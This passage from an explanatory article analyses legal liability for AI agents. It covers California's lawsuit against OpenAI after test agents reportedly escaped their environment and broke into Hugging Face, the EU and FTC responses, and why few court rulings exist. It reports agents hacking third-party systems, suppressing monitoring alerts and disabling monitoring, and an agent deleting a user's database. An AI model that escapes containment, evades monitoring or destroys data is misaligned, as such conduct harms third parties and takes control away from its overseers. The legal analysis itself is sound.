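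The second claim is that OpenAI is a public nuisance, meaning that it interferes with rights that a community or many people share. Bonta argues that OpenAI knowingly developed its technology "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect the public" (AFP, *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of the company's poor security (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026).

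OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri objected that the suit seems to single the company out for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published since July, its stronger safeguards, and its new framework for spotting agents that depart from instructions. He also promised to keep working with Bonta's office.

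Pusateri's point about other labs may help OpenAI more with public opinion than in court. If every lab knew that agents could misbehave in this way, the danger was easier to foresee. OpenAI would be helped more by showing that its precautions matched or exceeded the industry's usual ones, though Learned Hand held in 1932 that a whole industry can be careless.

The disclosure figures also need careful interpretation. Slashdot's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face, Other AI Model Loss of Control* (2026), quoting CNBC, reports that Bonta told reporters the 80 incidents involved "loss of control and access to third-party networks and websites". That could include anything from a serious intrusion to an agent opening a web page it should not have reached, and Bonta complains that OpenAI withheld the details he needed to tell which. The gap would be weak evidence of deception if the 53 missing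 incidents were trivial, but strong evidence if several resembled the attack on Hugging Face.

The deception claim depends less on the agents' conduct than the nuisance claim does. To prove deception, Bonta can compare what OpenAI told the public with what it knew, and why an agent broke into a particular company hardly matters. To prove nuisance, he has to connect OpenAI's choices to a danger facing the public, and OpenAI can dispute whether a break-in at one company, with access to five customer datasets, was such a danger.

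Ten California cities and counties previously used nuisance law to sue paint makers that had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing it was dangerous. The local governments won at trial, an appeals court upheld much of the judgment, and the companies settled in 2019 for $305 million. However, the lead paint was already on the walls of many houses, whereas most of the danger from OpenAI's tests lies in what a future agent might do.

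Bonta is asking for court orders to change OpenAI's practices, repayment of money it obtained improperly, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a judge counted the 80 incidents once against each of the two defendants, the penalties would be

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

which OpenAI would barely notice. If the judge instead counted every Californian whom the company misled, and there were a million of them, the same rule would give $5 billion. How a court counts violations may therefore matter more than the amount set for each one. The orders could matter most of all, since they could in effect set safety rules for testing that no legislature has written.

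Much of Bonta's case draws on what OpenAI has published about itself. Boone reports that Bonta cites the company's October disclosure that agents used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Using such reports as evidence is fair, but it gives other labs a reason to write fewer of them. A legal duty to report incidents would reduce that problem, because labs would be penalized for not reporting.

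Florida's attorney general has also sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices* lists counts of negligence, product liability, deception and nuisance. The suit concerns ChatGPT's effect on its users, including some who later hurt themselves or others. OpenAI can argue in this case that a person's decision came between the chatbot's answer and the harm, whereas no user's decision intervened in the incident involving its test agents and Hugging Face.

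### The FTC and the European Commission

The chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, has given his view of agents, but the agency has so far issued no rule on them. At a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026, the chair, Andrew Ferguson, resisted describing agents as actors that "break loose" with wills of their own, according to *Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction* (Hennis, 2026). He compared them to ordinary tools: if a tool carries out its user's instruction, people don't treat the tool itself as the problem. He also raised the possibility of using the FTC's existing authority over undisclosed data breaches against AI developers.

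Ferguson added that where companies had described systems acting beyond human control, later reviews of the audit trails showed the systems carrying out instructions. However, a system can pursue an assigned goal by a method that was not part of its instructions. OpenAI's agents were working on an assigned test, but nobody had told them to break into Hugging Face. Ferguson's approach still identifies OpenAI as a defendant, because it set the task and ran the system. It does not show whether OpenAI took enough care, which is most of what a court would have to decide.

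In a case like the deleted photographs, Hennis would hold the developer responsible for a faulty way of matching customer records, and the business for giving the agent access to them without a review step.

Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the European Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as December 2026. Both companies have disclosed that agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The Commission had already asked them how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). It has not accused either company of a specific breach.

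Some lawyers argue that the AI Act does not cover such tests. The Act excludes research, testing and development done before a system or model goes on the market, and its definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models still used only for research. On this reading, a company could have detailed duties under the Act for a model it sells but none for a stronger one that it only tests.

The Commission has two possible answers. The better one is that providers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce risks that stem from a model's development as well as its sale. This argument is easiest to make if the tested model was already on the market, or was a version of one that was. The other answer is that the exclusion for testing does not cover tests in real-world conditions, which an agent reaches when it enters another company's servers. However, the Act defines such tests as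 planned trials of a system for its intended purpose, and that definition does not fit an escape well. If the model had never been released, the lawyers who doubt that the Act applies have the stronger case.

### Which disputes turn on the agent's own choice

Most of these disputes fit older law because the court can look past the software to something a company did.

| Dispute | What a court has decided | What remains open or alleged | Role of the software's own choices |
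|---|---|---|---|
| Moffatt | Air Canada was careless and must pay | Nothing between the parties | None |
| Mobley | The claim that Workday acted as the employers' agent may proceed | Whether the tools discriminated | Small: the tool must do more than apply the employer's criteria |
| Amazon | Perplexity probably did not "access" Amazon | Contract claims, and liability under other laws | Small so far |
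| California | Nothing yet | Deception and public nuisance | Large for nuisance, small for deception |

The break-in at Hugging Face would be the hardest case to bring under the anti-hacking law that Amazon used. Perplexity escaped that law because a shopper's browser stood between its servers and Amazon. OpenAI could not use the same defence, because its own agents broke in and no customer was involved. Yet the law requires someone to access a computer intentionally, and OpenAI has described an intrusion that none of its staff intended. If a program is only a tool, it has no intention that a court could attribute to OpenAI. A court would then have to answer Hinderaker's question, unless it adopted Ayres and Balkin's proposal to presume that a program intends the foreseeable results of its actions.

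Bonta is suing over safeguards and public statements, and neither claim in itself requires proof that anyone at OpenAI meant to enter Hugging Face's systems.

### Why there are so few rulings

Agents that spend money and change records have been on general sale for only a short time, and lawsuits are slow. More than two years after Mobley sued, the court was still deciding which other applicants could join him. Appeals judges also prefer to rule narrowly, as they did in *Amazon v. Perplexity*, where they noted that there was "little to no existing caselaw" on responsibility for AI agents.

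Many losses are too small to be worth litigating. Moffatt could recover a few hundred dollars because he had access to a cheap tribunal where neither side needed a lawyer. Companies usually find it cheaper to pay a claim of that size than to contest it. Larger disputes can also end in private settlements, which compensate the victim but don't clarify the law for later cases. Similarly, Replit promised Jason Lemkin a refund after its agent deleted his database, which left the question of liability undecided.

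Contract terms keep other disputes out of court. Business software contracts commonly limit what the supplier has to pay, often to one year's fees, and exclude lost profits. If the shop pays £6,000 a year for its refund agent, and the agent sends £40,000 to the wrong accounts, the shop could recover at most £6,000 under such a cap. A long trial would make no sense, even if the agent was plainly defective. English courts can strike down an unreasonable cap, but the shop would have to risk the cost of a case to find out whether they would. Contracts may also send disputes to private arbitration, where the result is usually confidential, or require one company to cover claims against the other.

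The shortage of rulings is poor evidence that the law has failed, because companies may settle either when the law is clear and they expect to lose or when it is unclear and they don't want to be the test case. Disputes that reach a judge tend to involve someone who wants more than compensation. Amazon wants to decide who may shop in its store, and Bonta wants to change how OpenAI runs its tests, so neither has much reason to settle for money.
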